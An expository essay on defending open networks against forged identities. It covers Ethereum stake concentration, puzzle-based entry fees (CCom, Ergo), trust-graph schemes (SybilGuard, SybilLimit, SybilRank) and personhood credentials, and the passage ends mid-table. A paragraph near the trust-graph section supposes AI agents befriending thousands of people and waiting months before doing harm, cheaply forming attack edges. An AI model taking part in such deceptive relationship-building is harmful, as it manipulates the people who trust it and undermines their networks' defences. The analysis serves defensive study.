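The ledger shows the weight of every key but not who controls it. *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break* (2026) counted 807,356 Ethereum validator keys with 44.69 million ETH between them. Until 2025 a key could carry only 32 ETH, so large operators needed thousands of them. The limit is now 2,048 ETH, and operators are merging their keys. As a result, as few as 7,682 keys hold a third of the stake, compared with 465,496 if every key still held 32 ETH. This helps an attacker who has to break keys one at a time, as a future quantum computer might, but merging keys doesn't change the number of independent voters. Lido, which pools its users' ether, expected its own mergers to cut the network's total from about 880,000 keys to 628,000 without moving any stake to a new operator. The Defiant reported that the 265,000 keys involved belonged to 34 operators.

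Counting operators gives a much smaller number. Coinbase's *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026* reports that the exchange had 12.16% of the stake. That would fill nearly 149,000 keys of 32 ETH, all run by one company on machines from two cloud providers. Coinbase has promised never to exceed 30%, but the protocol does not enforce the promise. Figment, a staking company, reported 6.26%. In Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), Will Shannon of Lido estimated that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together have about 30% of the stake and run most of it in-house. Shannon works for a competitor, but Coinbase's own figure is consistent with the estimate.

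Lido is harder to classify. Its share alarmed critics when it reached 32% in 2022, but had fallen to 20.7% by June 2026, according to Four Pillars. Shannon argues that Lido is not a single voter, since about 700 operators run its validators, although the 34 professional ones account for about 88% of its stake. Lido's token holders cannot sign votes for these operators, but they decide who belongs to the professional group. In Blockworks' *Did Lido fly too close to the sun?*, a critic warned that token holders could punish operators who defied them, for instance over secret pressure to change the system. Lido is therefore best counted as many entities when considering a sudden attack, which needs the operators' signatures, but it is closer to a single entity when considering slow pressure, such as a policy of leaving out certain transactions.

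If Lido counts as one organisation, it and Coinbase have 32.9% of the stake, and one more large operator would take them past a third. If Lido counts as many, the three exchanges and Figment have about 36%, assuming their figures don't overlap. In both cases, three or four organisations could stop Ethereum from finalising blocks.

A common summary of such figures is the Nakamoto coefficient, which *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) defines as the smallest number of entities that together reach 51%. *A Detailed Comparative Analysis of Blockchain Consensus Mechanisms* (2025) gives Ethereum a coefficient of 2 to 3 and Cardano about 25. In the 2026 figures, Lido and the three exchanges together hold only about half of Ethereum's stake, so a coefficient of 2 to 3 fits the one-third threshold better than a 51% threshold. The coefficient depends heavily on the threshold and on what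 counts as an entity.

Slashing is also weaker because the people who operate validators often don't own the stake. Some groups of small operators in Lido deposit only 0.5 to 1.5 ETH of their own for each key, which carries 32 ETH of voting weight. If they attacked, most of the confiscated money would belong to innocent depositors, which is the collateral damage that targeted punishment should avoid. Budish and colleagues' model does not include this split, because each player votes with its own stake.

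### Rule by wealth

Critics object that proof of stake is rule by wealth, and that description is accurate. Running an Ethereum validator independently takes at least 32 ETH, or about $75,000 at October's price. People with less usually go through a service, which takes a commission and does the voting. Large holders who stake also get a bigger share of the votes than of the coins, because most ether is not staked. In October 2026 the investment company Bitmine had 5.2 million ETH staked, according to EconoTimes' *Bitmine Immersion Technologies Values Staked Ether (ETH) at $12.3 Billion* (2026). That was about 12% of all staked ether, although the company owned only about 5% of all ether. Stakers all earn roughly the same percentage in rewards, so the rewards do not widen the gap between them, but people who cannot stake fall behind.

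Proof of work also favours people with money, and large miners can negotiate lower prices for machines and electricity. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden argue that buying enough ether on an exchange is no less realistic than buying enough mining machines, so they reject the related complaint that proof of stake is closed to outsiders because outsiders have to buy coins from someone.

An established majority is harder to displace under proof of stake than under proof of work, however. Opponents of a dominant miner can switch on new machines without its consent. New validators have to register their stake through a transaction on the ledger, and validators with two-thirds of the existing stake can keep leaving those transactions out. As a last resort, the minority can continue on a separate copy of the ledger without the majority's stake, but this works only if users and exchanges switch to that copy.

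There is still a good reason to weight votes by money in a payment ledger. A large stakeholder cannot spend other people's coins without their signatures, and if it signs two conflicting histories, those signatures are clear enough evidence for the protocol to confiscate its stake automatically. The same reasoning does not extend to questions such as which posts a forum should remove, because a rich voter who judges posts badly does not produce contradictory signatures that the protocol could use as grounds for confiscation.

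## Entry fees that rise when an attack begins

A network can also keep one vote per identity and charge for each identity. Honest members then have equal votes regardless of wealth, and ordinary voting protocols work as long as attackers hold a small enough share of the identities.

The entry fee is usually a puzzle. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) calls this resource burning, which means using up a resource in a way that others can easily verify and trace to a particular identity. The resource can be computing power, storage or human effort, as in CAPTCHAs, the picture and text puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Stake does not count, because voting with coins does not use them up.

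### Why constant testing costs too much

A test shows only how many identities an attacker can support at that moment, so the obvious approach is to keep testing. Honest members must then do the work even when nobody is attacking. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, describe a design called REMP, in which members solve puzzles at regular intervals. The workload has to be set for the largest attack the designers expect. If attackers have an eighteenth of the total computing power, honest members must constantly do 17 times as much computation as the attackers would in that largest attack.

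Bitcoin's miners accept such costs because they earn block rewards. Many other open networks pay their members nothing.

### Entry puzzles and purges

*Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) presents an algorithm called CCom, in which a newcomer solves one puzzle of standard difficulty to join. CCom tests existing members only when the joins and departures since the last test add up to a third of the membership. In this test, called a purge, all members receive a new puzzle at the same time. They have one round to return a solution, which is long enough to solve a standard puzzle and send the answer. Anyone who fails loses membership.

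Purges are necessary because newcomers solve their entry puzzles at different times, so an attacker can reuse one computer to accumulate identities, as in Douceur's model. The attacker's share also grows whenever honest members leave. After a purge, the attacker keeps only as many identities as its computing power can support in one round.

Each purge puzzle includes the member's public key and a random string that nobody knows until the purge begins. An attacker therefore cannot solve purge puzzles in advance or use one solution for two identities. CCom's entry puzzles contain a timestamp instead of the random string, so an attacker can prepare solutions early by using future timestamps. This does no harm, since the entry puzzles only have to require computational work.

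A later algorithm, Ergo, holds a purge whenever joins and departures add up to an eleventh of the membership. Gupta and colleagues prove that attackers then always hold less than a sixth of the identities, provided they have at most an eighteenth of the resource the puzzles consume. Suppose a network has 1,980 members just after a purge, at most 110 of them forged. The next purge comes after 180 joins and departures. In the worst case, all 180 are forged identities joining, which gives the attackers 290 of 2,160 identities, or 13.4%, well within the one-third bound.

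A central server can keep the membership list and issue the puzzles. Without one, a randomly chosen committee does this work and selects a new committee after every purge. The proof shows that the committee needs to grow only with the logarithm of the membership, but the constants in the proof are impractically large and would require more than 40,000 committee seats for a network of 10,000 members.

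### Setting the price

A flat entry fee lets an attacker force purges with little work. In the network of 1,980 members, an attacker can add 180 forged identities by solving 180 puzzles, and the resulting purge makes 1,870 honest members solve one puzzle each.

Ergo makes the entry puzzle harder when many identities are joining. The difficulty is one plus the number of identities that joined within a recent window, whose length is the average time between honest joins. If 100 honest newcomers join every hour, the window is 36 seconds. Normally about one other identity has joined in that time, so a newcomer must do the work of about two standard puzzles. If an attacker adds 50 identities within one window, they must solve the equivalent of 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 puzzles, while an honest newcomer who arrives just afterwards must solve the equivalent of 51. The attacker's work grows with the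 square of the number of forged identities, while the newcomer's grows only in proportion to that number.

Nobody can tell which newcomers are honest, so Ergo has to estimate the honest joining rate. It waits until the membership list differs from an earlier copy by five-twelfths of its current size, counting both added and removed names, and then divides the current size by the elapsed time. If the list always has 240 names, the wait ends when 50 of them are new and 50 old ones have gone. Attackers hold fewer than 40 names in total, so more than ten of the new ones are honest, and forged identities alone cannot end the wait.

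The estimate could also go wrong if many honest newcomers joined and left without changing the list. The proof excludes this by assuming that honest members leave at random, so newcomers are no more likely to leave than anyone else. Even if honest members join at a perfectly steady rate, the proof allows the estimate to be up to 88 times too low or 1,867 times too high. In Gupta and colleagues' simulations, the estimate was always within a factor of ten of the true value.

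The purges, not the entry fee, limit the attackers' share. A bad estimate therefore makes the defence use more resources, but it doesn't let the share of forged identities exceed the proven limit.

### What each side spends

Let *T* be the attacker's work per hour, measured in standard puzzles, and *J* the number of honest newcomers per hour. Under CCom, honest members work at a rate of order *T* + *J*, so their work grows in proportion to the attacker's. GMCom, an algorithm from the same 2019 paper, introduced the rising entry fee and reduced this rate to the order of √(*T*(*J* + 1)) + *J*, but it required honest newcomers to arrive fairly evenly. Ergo has a bound of the same order even when newcomers arrive in bursts and their rate repeatedly doubles or halves, although its constants grow quickly with such variation. Unless *J* is very small, the bound is practically √(*TJ*) + *J*.

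The square root comes from balancing two costs. A low entry price admits many forged identities, which cause frequent purges, and a high one burdens honest newcomers. With *T* = 10,000 and *J* = 100, and counting one puzzle of purge costs for every join, the trade-off looks like this:

| Entry price | Forged identities per hour | Honest newcomers pay | Purges cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
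| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |

The best entry fee is about 10 puzzles, the ratio of all joins to honest joins, and Ergo's window approximates this ratio. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 puzzles per hour, compared with 10,100 for CCom.

Gupta and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for algorithms that set the entry fee from the rates at which honest and forged identities join, hold a purge whenever a fixed fraction of the membership has changed, and require every member to do at least a fixed amount of work in each purge. The attacker adds identities at a steady rate, as fast as its resources allow, and abandons them at each purge. If the fee is at most the ratio of forged to honest joins, at least √(*TJ*) forged identities join per hour, and the purges require at least that order of work. If the fee is higher, honest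 newcomers together do more than √(*TJ*) work per hour to join. A different kind of algorithm might do better, but it is hard to see how one could limit forged identities without testing everyone after a large change in membership.

The constants matter for small attacks. Ergo holds a purge whenever membership changes by one-eleventh, so the members together solve about 11 puzzles for every join or departure. Suppose the estimate of *J* is exact and honest members leave as fast as they join. An attacker who solves *T* = 10,000 puzzles per hour can then add about 900 identities per hour. Together with the 100 honest newcomers, this produces ten joins in each 36-second window, and each newcomer must solve 11 puzzles to enter. Each hour, the honest newcomers solve 1,100 puzzles in total and the members solve about 12,000 in purges, so the honest side solves more puzzles than the attacker.

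By the same calculation, the honest side starts to spend less than the attacker once *T* reaches about 17,000. When the attacker spends a million, the honest side spends only about 121,000. Under CCom it would spend about 3 million, even though CCom purges less often and guarantees only that forged identities stay below three-eighths.

Gupta and colleagues simulated attackers who solved up to about a million puzzles per second. The simulations used a week of recorded joins and departures from Bitcoin and statistical models of three other networks. Honest members did up to 100 times less puzzle-solving work under Ergo than under earlier defences.

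### When the assumptions fail

A cap of one-eighteenth on the attackers' resources is strict, given that Bitcoin tolerates almost half. The algorithm does not enforce the cap. An attacker who can rent half of the total computing power for a single round keeps half of the identities in that round's purge. The attacker may need the machines for only a few minutes, because its own joins count towards the threshold that triggers the purge and so let it influence the timing.

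Raising the cap to one-ninth would in principle keep forged identities below a third, but the proof for the estimate would fail because every new identity on the list could then be forged. CCom needs no estimate and tolerates attackers with up to a sixth of the computing power, which is enough for protocols with a one-half bound.

Honest members also have to answer each purge in time. If messages can take up to Δ rounds to arrive, the purge has to stay open for another 2Δ rounds, and the attacker can keep computing throughout. Gupta and colleagues calculate that an attacker with a fraction α of the computing power then has the same effect as one with

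α(2Δ + 1) / (1 + 2αΔ)

in a network without delays. With α = 1/18 and a delay of one round, this is 15%, far above the cap. A standard puzzle must therefore take much longer to solve than a message takes to arrive.

A member who is offline during a purge loses their place and must pay the current entry fee to return. Ergo's proof assumes that less than a twelfth of the honest members leave in any one round. An attacker could try to break this assumption by triggering a purge at night, when many members are offline.

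The proof also assumes that all honest members can do the same amount of work. In practice the purge puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest of them, which brings back the problem Douceur identified. Suppose some of the 1,870 honest members use old phones, and a laptop can solve 20 puzzles in the time a phone needs for one. An attacker with 110 laptops can then support 2,200 identities, more than the number of honest members. Most of the honest members may have laptops too, but each presents only one identity and leaves the rest of its computing power unused.

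### Poor newcomers and a rich attacker

The total computational work done by honest members can be low even when each newcomer must do a lot. Existing members solve one standard puzzle per purge, while newcomers face the full entry fee set during the attack. The formula also takes the number of honest newcomers as given. Someone who gives up on joining does no work, so the honest total can be low because the fee has kept people out.

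An attacker may want to raise the entry fee for honest newcomers. Holding Ergo's fee at *p* puzzles requires the attacker to solve roughly *p*²*J* puzzles per hour, where *J* is the number of honest newcomers per hour, so this takes less work when fewer arrive. Suppose one arrives per hour and a standard puzzle takes a laptop 30 seconds. An attacker can then hold the fee at 100 puzzles with about 83 laptops running continuously. An honest newcomer with a similar laptop needs 50 minutes to join, and one with a phone ten times slower needs more than eight hours.

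Since August 2023, Tor has offered a related system of puzzles to protect onion services, formerly called hidden services, from floods of connection requests. The puzzles don't defend against forged identities, but they too become harder during an attack. According to the Tor Project's *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services*, solving one normally takes 5 milliseconds on a fast computer and 30 on slower hardware, but can take up to about a minute during an attack.

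*Onions Got Puzzled* (Lee, Kim and Kang, 2025) showed on the live Tor network that attackers could raise the difficulty for everyone without flooding the service. The attack needed only a handful of four-core laptops and cost a couple of dollars per hour, less than a hundredth of the cost of a conventional flood. Most clients still had no connection after 60 seconds, whereas connecting typically takes about 10 seconds without an attack. The Tor Project has acknowledged the weakness in a proposal for a new way to adjust the difficulty.

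Lee and colleagues argue that onion services must trade protection from sudden floods against resistance to manipulation, because a rule that raises the difficulty quickly is easy to manipulate. Part of the problem is specific to Tor, whose anonymity prevents a service from giving each client timely feedback. Ergo is harder to manipulate because every identity that raises the entry fee has had to meet one itself. But this protects newcomers only if the fees deter the attacker.

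Refusing identities that are probably fake would keep the entry fee lower for everyone else. Gupta and colleagues simulated Ergo with SybilFuse, a classifier that judges identities by their connections in a social network, and assumed it was right 98% of the time. In the largest attacks, Ergo then used as little as a thousandth of the resources that earlier defences used, but the classifier would also turn away one honest newcomer in 50. Ergo would still need purges, because even a classifier with an error rate of one in a million would eventually let a persistent attacker build up a majority.

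## Trust graphs: limiting false identities by their ties to honest people

An attacker can generate keys and rent computers in bulk, but has to win the trust of honest people one at a time. Defences based on trust graphs use this difference by treating identities as points in a network, with a tie between two identities if the people behind them know and trust each other. Forged identities then gain influence only through their ties to honest people.

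### Attack edges and fast mixing

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) calls a tie between an honest identity and a forged one an attack edge. Suppose Mallory has fooled Alice into trusting her, and they have agreed on a secret key over the phone. Mallory can create a thousand more identities, but Alice attributes every message that uses this key to the same tie, so Mallory still has one attack edge. Her identities can also vouch for each other, which was enough to defeat the vouching schemes that Douceur analysed, but the new ties are all between Mallory's own identities, so they add no attack edges.

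Hijacked computers help an attacker only if their owners already belong to the network, so an attacker would gain nothing from a botnet like Kimwolf if the owners of its TV boxes were not members. A member's hijacked computer adds as many attack edges as the member has friends, and Yu and colleagues suggest that members keep their number of friends below a constant such as 30.

If there are many forged identities and few attack edges, the network has a bottleneck, which random walks can reveal. A walk starts at one person and moves to a randomly chosen friend at each step. After enough steps, the chance of being at any given person depends only on how many friends that person has, not on where the walk began. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time. The defences assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, meaning that its mixing time grows only with the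 logarithm of its size. A short walk that starts there can then reach any honest person, but it rarely crosses one of the few attack edges.

### SybilGuard

In SybilGuard, a participant called the verifier decides whether to accept another identity, the suspect. Both use random routes, which are random walks where each participant decides once, at random, where to send routes arriving from each friend. Bob might send everything from Alice to Carol, everything from Carol to Dan, and everything from Dan to Alice. Two routes that cross the same tie in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. Anyone can also trace a route backwards, because all the routes Bob sends to a given friend came from a single friend.

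The protocol then works as follows:

1. Each participant sends its public key along a random route through each of its friends. Everyone on the route records the key, together with the number of steps it has travelled.
2. The verifier checks whether the suspect's routes cross its own, and asks the person at each crossing whether the suspect's key is on record there.
3. Each of the verifier's routes that finds such a crossing counts as a vote for the suspect, and the verifier accepts the suspect if at least half of its routes do.

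Honest routes usually cross for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. Even in a network of a million people, two routes that each pass through about a thousand at random have a good chance of having someone in common. The routes therefore need to be on the order of √*n* log *n* steps long, where *n* is the number of honest participants. For a million participants, Yu and colleagues used 1,906 steps.

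Forged identities can reach the verifier's routes only across an attack edge. All routes that cross the same attack edge merge and can differ only in how many steps they have already taken. Each person on the merged route records one key per step number, so the verifier accepts at most 1,906 forged identities through each attack edge.

This bound holds only while the verifier's routes stay among honest people. If a route crosses an attack edge, the attacker controls the records on it and can get any number of identities approved. In the million-member network, more than half of all routes cross an attack edge once there are about 15,000 of them, and SybilGuard's guarantees no longer hold.

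### SybilLimit

Long routes cause both problems because they give the attacker more places to register keys and are more likely to stray. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaces them with many short ones. In the million-member network, each participant sends out 10,000 routes of ten steps, each with a fresh set of random directions. Only the last tie on each route, called its tail, counts. The suspect registers its key at its tails and must pass two tests.

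The first is the intersection condition, which requires the suspect to have registered at one of the verifier's tails. The network has about 10.9 million ties, or 21.9 million counting each direction. Two honest participants with 10,000 random tails each will share 10,000² / 21.9 million ≈ 4.6 tails on average, so the chance that they share none is about 1%. Each attack edge gives the attacker at most ten tails per set of directions, and most of those never match one of the verifier's.

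The balance condition limits how many identities an attacker can bring in through routes that cross an attack edge. With 1,000 attack edges, about five of a typical verifier's 10,000 routes cross one, and without a limit the attacker could use those five to bring in any number of identities. The verifier therefore keeps a counter for each of its tails. When it accepts a suspect, it adds one to the lowest counter among the tails it shares with that suspect. It rejects a suspect who would push that counter far above the average, with the limit set at about four times the average in the experiments. If a verifier has accepted a million honest participants through 10,000 tails, the average is 100, so each route that crosses an attack edge can admit only about 400 identities.

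No participant knows the total number of ties in the network, so each must work out how many routes it needs. A verifier picks a test group by following random routes, which mostly end at honest people. It then doubles its number of routes until it accepts about 95% of the group. The attacker cannot tell which honest people are in the group, so it cannot make the verifier stop early without also helping other honest suspects get accepted.

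The results for a million honest participants differ greatly:

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Forged identities accepted per attack edge | up to 1,906 | about 10 |
| Forged identities accepted with 1,000 attack edges | 1.9 million | 10,000 |
| Their share of all accepted identities | 66% | 1% |
| Attack edges needed to reach a one-third share | about 260 | about 50,000 |

SybilLimit is close to the best possible defence that relies only on mixing. An attacker can always place a small cluster of forged identities behind each attack edge, and the enlarged network will mix about as fast as an honest network of the same size. Yu and colleagues prove that any such defence must therefore accept some constant number of forged identities per attack edge.

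Neither protocol produces a common membership list. Each verifier decides for itself which identities to accept, so it rejects a few honest people and its list differs slightly from its neighbours' lists. A small fraction of honest verifiers, usually those close to attack edges, have no proven protection. This is good enough for choosing where to store copies of a file, but a voting protocol like PBFT would need its members to agree on one list.

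### SybilRank

The operator of a social network can see all the ties, so it does not need participants to send out routes. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes SybilRank, which starts from a few accounts, called seeds, that employees have verified as genuine. SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust among the seeds. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its friends in equal parts. After about log *n* rounds, SybilRank stops and ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends.

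Stopping early is essential. In a nine-account example, 648 units of trust start at two honest accounts. After four rounds, the four fake accounts have 98 units between them, and each has less trust per friend than any honest account. After more than 50 rounds, every account has about 27 units per friend, so the ranking is useless.

Dividing each account's score by its number of friends stops fake accounts from raising their rank by befriending each other. If attack edges fall at random in a fast-mixing network, the number of fakes that outrank honest accounts is at most on the order of log *n* per attack edge. But the ranking has no natural cut-off, because fakes with many real friends can rank high. Cao and colleagues therefore had human inspectors work upwards from the bottom.

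Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Tuenti employees inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all were fake. They also inspected random samples of 100 from every 50,000 accounts further up the ranking, which indicated that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. When Tuenti relied on complaints from users, only about 5% of the accounts it inspected were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that finding 180,000 fakes would take 570 hours of work with SybilRank and 10,300 without it.

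Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the proportion of fakes dropped to about 50% and then to 10%, as the remaining fakes had more friends who were real users. Tuenti kept its total number of fake accounts confidential, so the test shows that the accounts SybilRank ranked lowest were usually fake, but not how many fakes it missed.

### Do real networks mix fast?

Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on data from two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers in which they treated co-authors as friends. Routes of 10 to 15 steps were enough. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured mixing directly in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010) and found that it took far longer. Even to approximate full mixing loosely, walks from the worst starting points needed at least 100 to 400 steps on DBLP, YouTube and Facebook, and 1,500 to 2,500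 on LiveJournal.

The two results are compatible. Most people are better connected than the worst cases, although even typical walks took longer to mix than SybilLimit's 10 to 15 steps. Yu and colleagues had also removed people with few ties before running their tests. When Mohaisen and colleagues removed such people from DBLP, it mixed much faster but shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497, and a defence that works only after excluding three-quarters of the members is of limited use to an open network.

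Longer routes would let those people in but would also admit more forged identities. Mohaisen and colleagues put the number of forged identities that SybilLimit accepts at the route length times the number of attack edges. With 1,000 attack edges, 100-step routes would admit 100,000 forged identities, and 1,500-step routes would admit 1.5 million, more than the number of honest members in the earlier example.

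Slow mixing usually means that people form separate communities. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes on an artificial network made of two communities of 256 people. All four ranked members of the verifier's own community above everyone else, but they ordered the people within each community differently. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities detected forged identities about as well as the specialised schemes.

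Trust-graph schemes cannot easily distinguish an honest but distant community from a cluster of forged identities. When Viswanath and colleagues rewired an artificial network to separate its communities more sharply, without changing the number of people or ties, the accuracy of all four schemes they tested fell almost to that of random guessing. Across eight real networks, accuracy correlated at −0.81 with the strength of community structure. SybilRank reduces this problem by placing seeds in every large community, but the operator must be able to find the communities and check people in each.

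### Fake accounts with real friends

Evidence from some networks also contradicts the assumption that attack edges are scarce. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied 650,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users. More than 70% had no ties to other fakes. They sent friend requests to popular users, who were more likely to accept strangers, and so blended into the honest part of the network.

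A limit per attack edge does little against such accounts. If 1,000 fakes have 20 real friends each, they have 20,000 attack edges, and a scheme that allows ten identities per edge would allow 200,000. On Tuenti, by contrast, people could join only by invitation, so each fake started with a tie to its inviter, and fakes often formed dense groups. The Renren sample may overstate the difference, because much of it came from detecting spam and unusual friend requests, which would miss fakes that sent neither.

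Fake accounts on Renren could easily befriend real users. In a sample of 1,000 fake accounts, users accepted 26% of their friend requests, compared with 79% of requests from ordinary users. Renren let an account send almost 50 requests a day before requiring a CAPTCHA. At those rates, 1,000 fake accounts could gain 100,000 attack edges in about eight days.

SybilGuard requires the kind of trust that exists between colleagues or relatives, so it was not meant for ties like these. But Mohaisen and colleagues found that networks based on real acquaintance, such as those of physicists who write papers together, tend to mix more slowly than networks of online friends. A designer can therefore require strong ties and leave some honest people poorly connected, or allow weak ties that attackers can collect.

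Later detectors use how people respond to fakes. *Íntegro* predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their ties less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank on Tuenti. SybilEdge, described in *Friend or Faux* (2020), scores new Facebook accounts by whom they try to befriend and how those people respond. Given one fake and one genuine new account, it ranks the fake as more suspicious over 90% of the time, even when the accounts have sent only a few friend requests.

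AI agents threaten the premise behind all of these methods, that it is hard to win honest people's trust at scale. Yu and colleagues judged in 2006 that making real friends in large numbers was "quite difficult", and for a human attacker the main obstacle is time. An AI agent can hold thousands of friendly conversations at once, remember each person's interests and wait months before doing any harm. If people accepted its requests as readily as those of ordinary users, SybilEdge would also lose much of the difference in acceptance rates that it relies on. Friends may correctly judge that an account is helpful and honest in conversation, but they cannot judge whether the same operator runs a thousand others.

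The honest part of the network can mix as fast as before, and SybilLimit's cap of about ten forged identities per attack edge can still hold. An attacker with ten million accounts but only 100 ties to honest members would get about 1,000 accepted. But AI agents could make those ties much easier to form. To reach one third of the identities in the million-member network, an attacker needs about 50,000 attack edges. If each takes a person two hours of conversation, that is 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. If an AI agent can form each one for ten cents, the total is $5,000. Requiring people to exchange keys face to face would again require human effort for each tie, but would shut out anyone who has never met a member in person.

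## Personhood credentials: one identity for each human being

A network can give each person one identity without its members meeting each other if each member proves once to an issuer that they are a human being who has not applied before. They can then use the resulting credential everywhere else. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) sets two requirements for such a credential. The issuer must give each person at most one, and the holder must appear under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody should be able to link those pseudonyms to each other or to the person, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

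If personhood credentials worked perfectly, the number *g* of identities per attacker in Douceur's formula would be one, so an attacker with a data centre would have the same vote as someone with an old phone.

### Humanness, uniqueness and legal identity

A service might want to know three different things about an account:

- **Humanness:** a person is behind it, and not just a program.
- **Uniqueness:** the same person has no other account there.
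- **Legal identity:** the person has a particular name and date of birth.

A CAPTCHA tests only whether a user is human at one moment, so one patient person can open a thousand accounts. A passport scan establishes that a user is human, unique, and a particular named person, which is more than a forum needs to know. Phone numbers and payment cards don't reliably establish any of the three, because anyone can get many virtual ones.

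A fault bound depends on each participant having only one identity. Tying identities to people helps because people, unlike programs, are hard to copy and so can be counted. Legal identity is one of several ways to count them.

### Three ways to count each person once

An issuer can check a passport or national identity card and record that its number has been used, without recording which credential the holder received. The issuer then rejects any second application with the same number.

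The European Union is building public infrastructure that could support personhood credentials. By December 2026 every member state must offer residents a digital wallet containing official identity data. According to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), the data set must be unique within the member state, so a person with ties to two countries might still obtain one from each.

Identity documents are useful only if the issuer can check them reliably. Many services ask for a selfie with a driving licence, but Adler and colleagues point out that AI tools can already fake such a selfie. Criminals can also buy photographs of real people holding their passports. US government guidance suggested asking applicants on a video call to turn their heads, which AI-generated faces can increasingly do. But AI cannot forge the digital signature on the data in a modern passport's chip. Adler and colleagues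 therefore want every credential to depend on something physical at enrolment and on cryptography afterwards.

Biometric systems compare bodies instead of documents. The largest is World ID, developed by Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. (Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI, but their paper explicitly endorses no particular system.) A spherical device, the Orb, photographs the applicant's irises and checks that a living person is present. According to Blockworks' *Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet*, the Orb then turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same eye, and sends out only the embedding. If it matches no earlier embedding, the system adds the applicant to a list of verified people.

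World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, put the number at more than 18 million in July 2026. It also reported that 39 million people had joined the network, but more than half of them had never visited an Orb. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that about 1.1 million of the sign-ups were in North America.

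The third approach uses the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed pseudonym parties, where people gather in many places at the same time and each receives one anonymous token. The organisers need no names, documents or biometrics, but they have to repeat the event whenever the tokens expire. Idena, a cryptocurrency launched in 2019, moved this idea online by having all its members solve puzzles at the same time.

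Issuers can also ask existing members to vouch for newcomers, as in a trust graph, but someone with several separate circles of friends may get several credentials.

### How a service-specific pseudonym works

Suppose Alice has enrolled with an issuer that has a million members. Her phone generated a pair of keys, and the issuer added the public one to a published list. Adler and colleagues sketch how she could then join a forum:

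1. Her phone hashes her private key together with the forum's name. The result, called a nullifier, is her pseudonym there.
2. The phone sends the forum the nullifier and a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the sender knows a private key matching some key on the issuer's list, and computed the nullifier from that private key and the forum's name.
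3. The forum checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its records. If it is new, the forum stores it and opens an account.

If Alice tries to open a second account, her key and the forum's name produce the same nullifier as before, so the forum refuses. If she joins a shop, the shop's name produces an unrelated number. The forum and the shop cannot tell that the two numbers came from one person, and neither can the issuer, which never had her private key. The proof has to show that Alice calculated the nullifier correctly, because otherwise she could send a new random number each time.

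The private key must also be impossible to guess. If the phone hashed Alice's passport number instead, anyone with a list of passport numbers could compute everyone's pseudonyms.

Small changes to the hash's input allow other rules. A forum that permits three accounts per person can have the phone include a 1, 2 or 3. A weekly poll can include the date, so that votes from different weeks can't be linked either. To ban someone, the forum blocks their nullifier without learning who they are.

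Lost phones are harder to deal with. If Alice gets a new key, all her nullifiers change, and the forum can't recognize her as an existing member. She could use this to escape a ban or to keep her old account alongside a new one. The issuer can remove the old key from its list, but this helps the forum only if it regularly asks members for a fresh proof. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of one credential per person weakens if replacing a credential is too easy.

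The mathematics hides only the credential, so internet addresses and browser settings can still link Alice's visits. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines these properties and gives efficient constructions that meet them.

Europe's wallets cannot yet produce such pseudonyms. Porcelli proposes an interim system based on blind signatures, with which an issuer can sign a token without seeing it. The issuer checks the wallet and signs *k* tokens per period. A website accepts each token once, and even with the issuer's help it cannot find out who received it. If a site accepts several issuers, and issuer *i* provides *k*ᵢ tokens, one person can appear there as at most

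*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … 

visitors per period. This assumes that the issuers are honest and that each person has only one pseudonym with each of them. But the current wallet design lets users delete a pseudonym and create another, so a person can keep collecting *k* more tokens. The wallets can therefore prove humanness to a private issuer, but they do not yet enforce uniqueness.

### False matches multiply with enrolment

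Checking a document number means looking for an exact match. Two scans of the same iris are never identical, so a biometric system has to use a threshold for how similar scans must be to count as a match, and sometimes scans of two different people meet it.

Let *f* be the chance of a false match in one comparison. If *N* people have already enrolled, the system compares a newcomer with all of them. When errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest newcomer is

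1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

which is close to *Nf* while that number is small. A rate of one in a million is good enough for unlocking a phone, which makes a single comparison. With 18 million people enrolled, it would reject practically everyone. The table shows two much lower rates, chosen for illustration:

| People already enrolled | Chance of wrongful rejection if *f* is one in a billion | Chance if *f* is one in a trillion |
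|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
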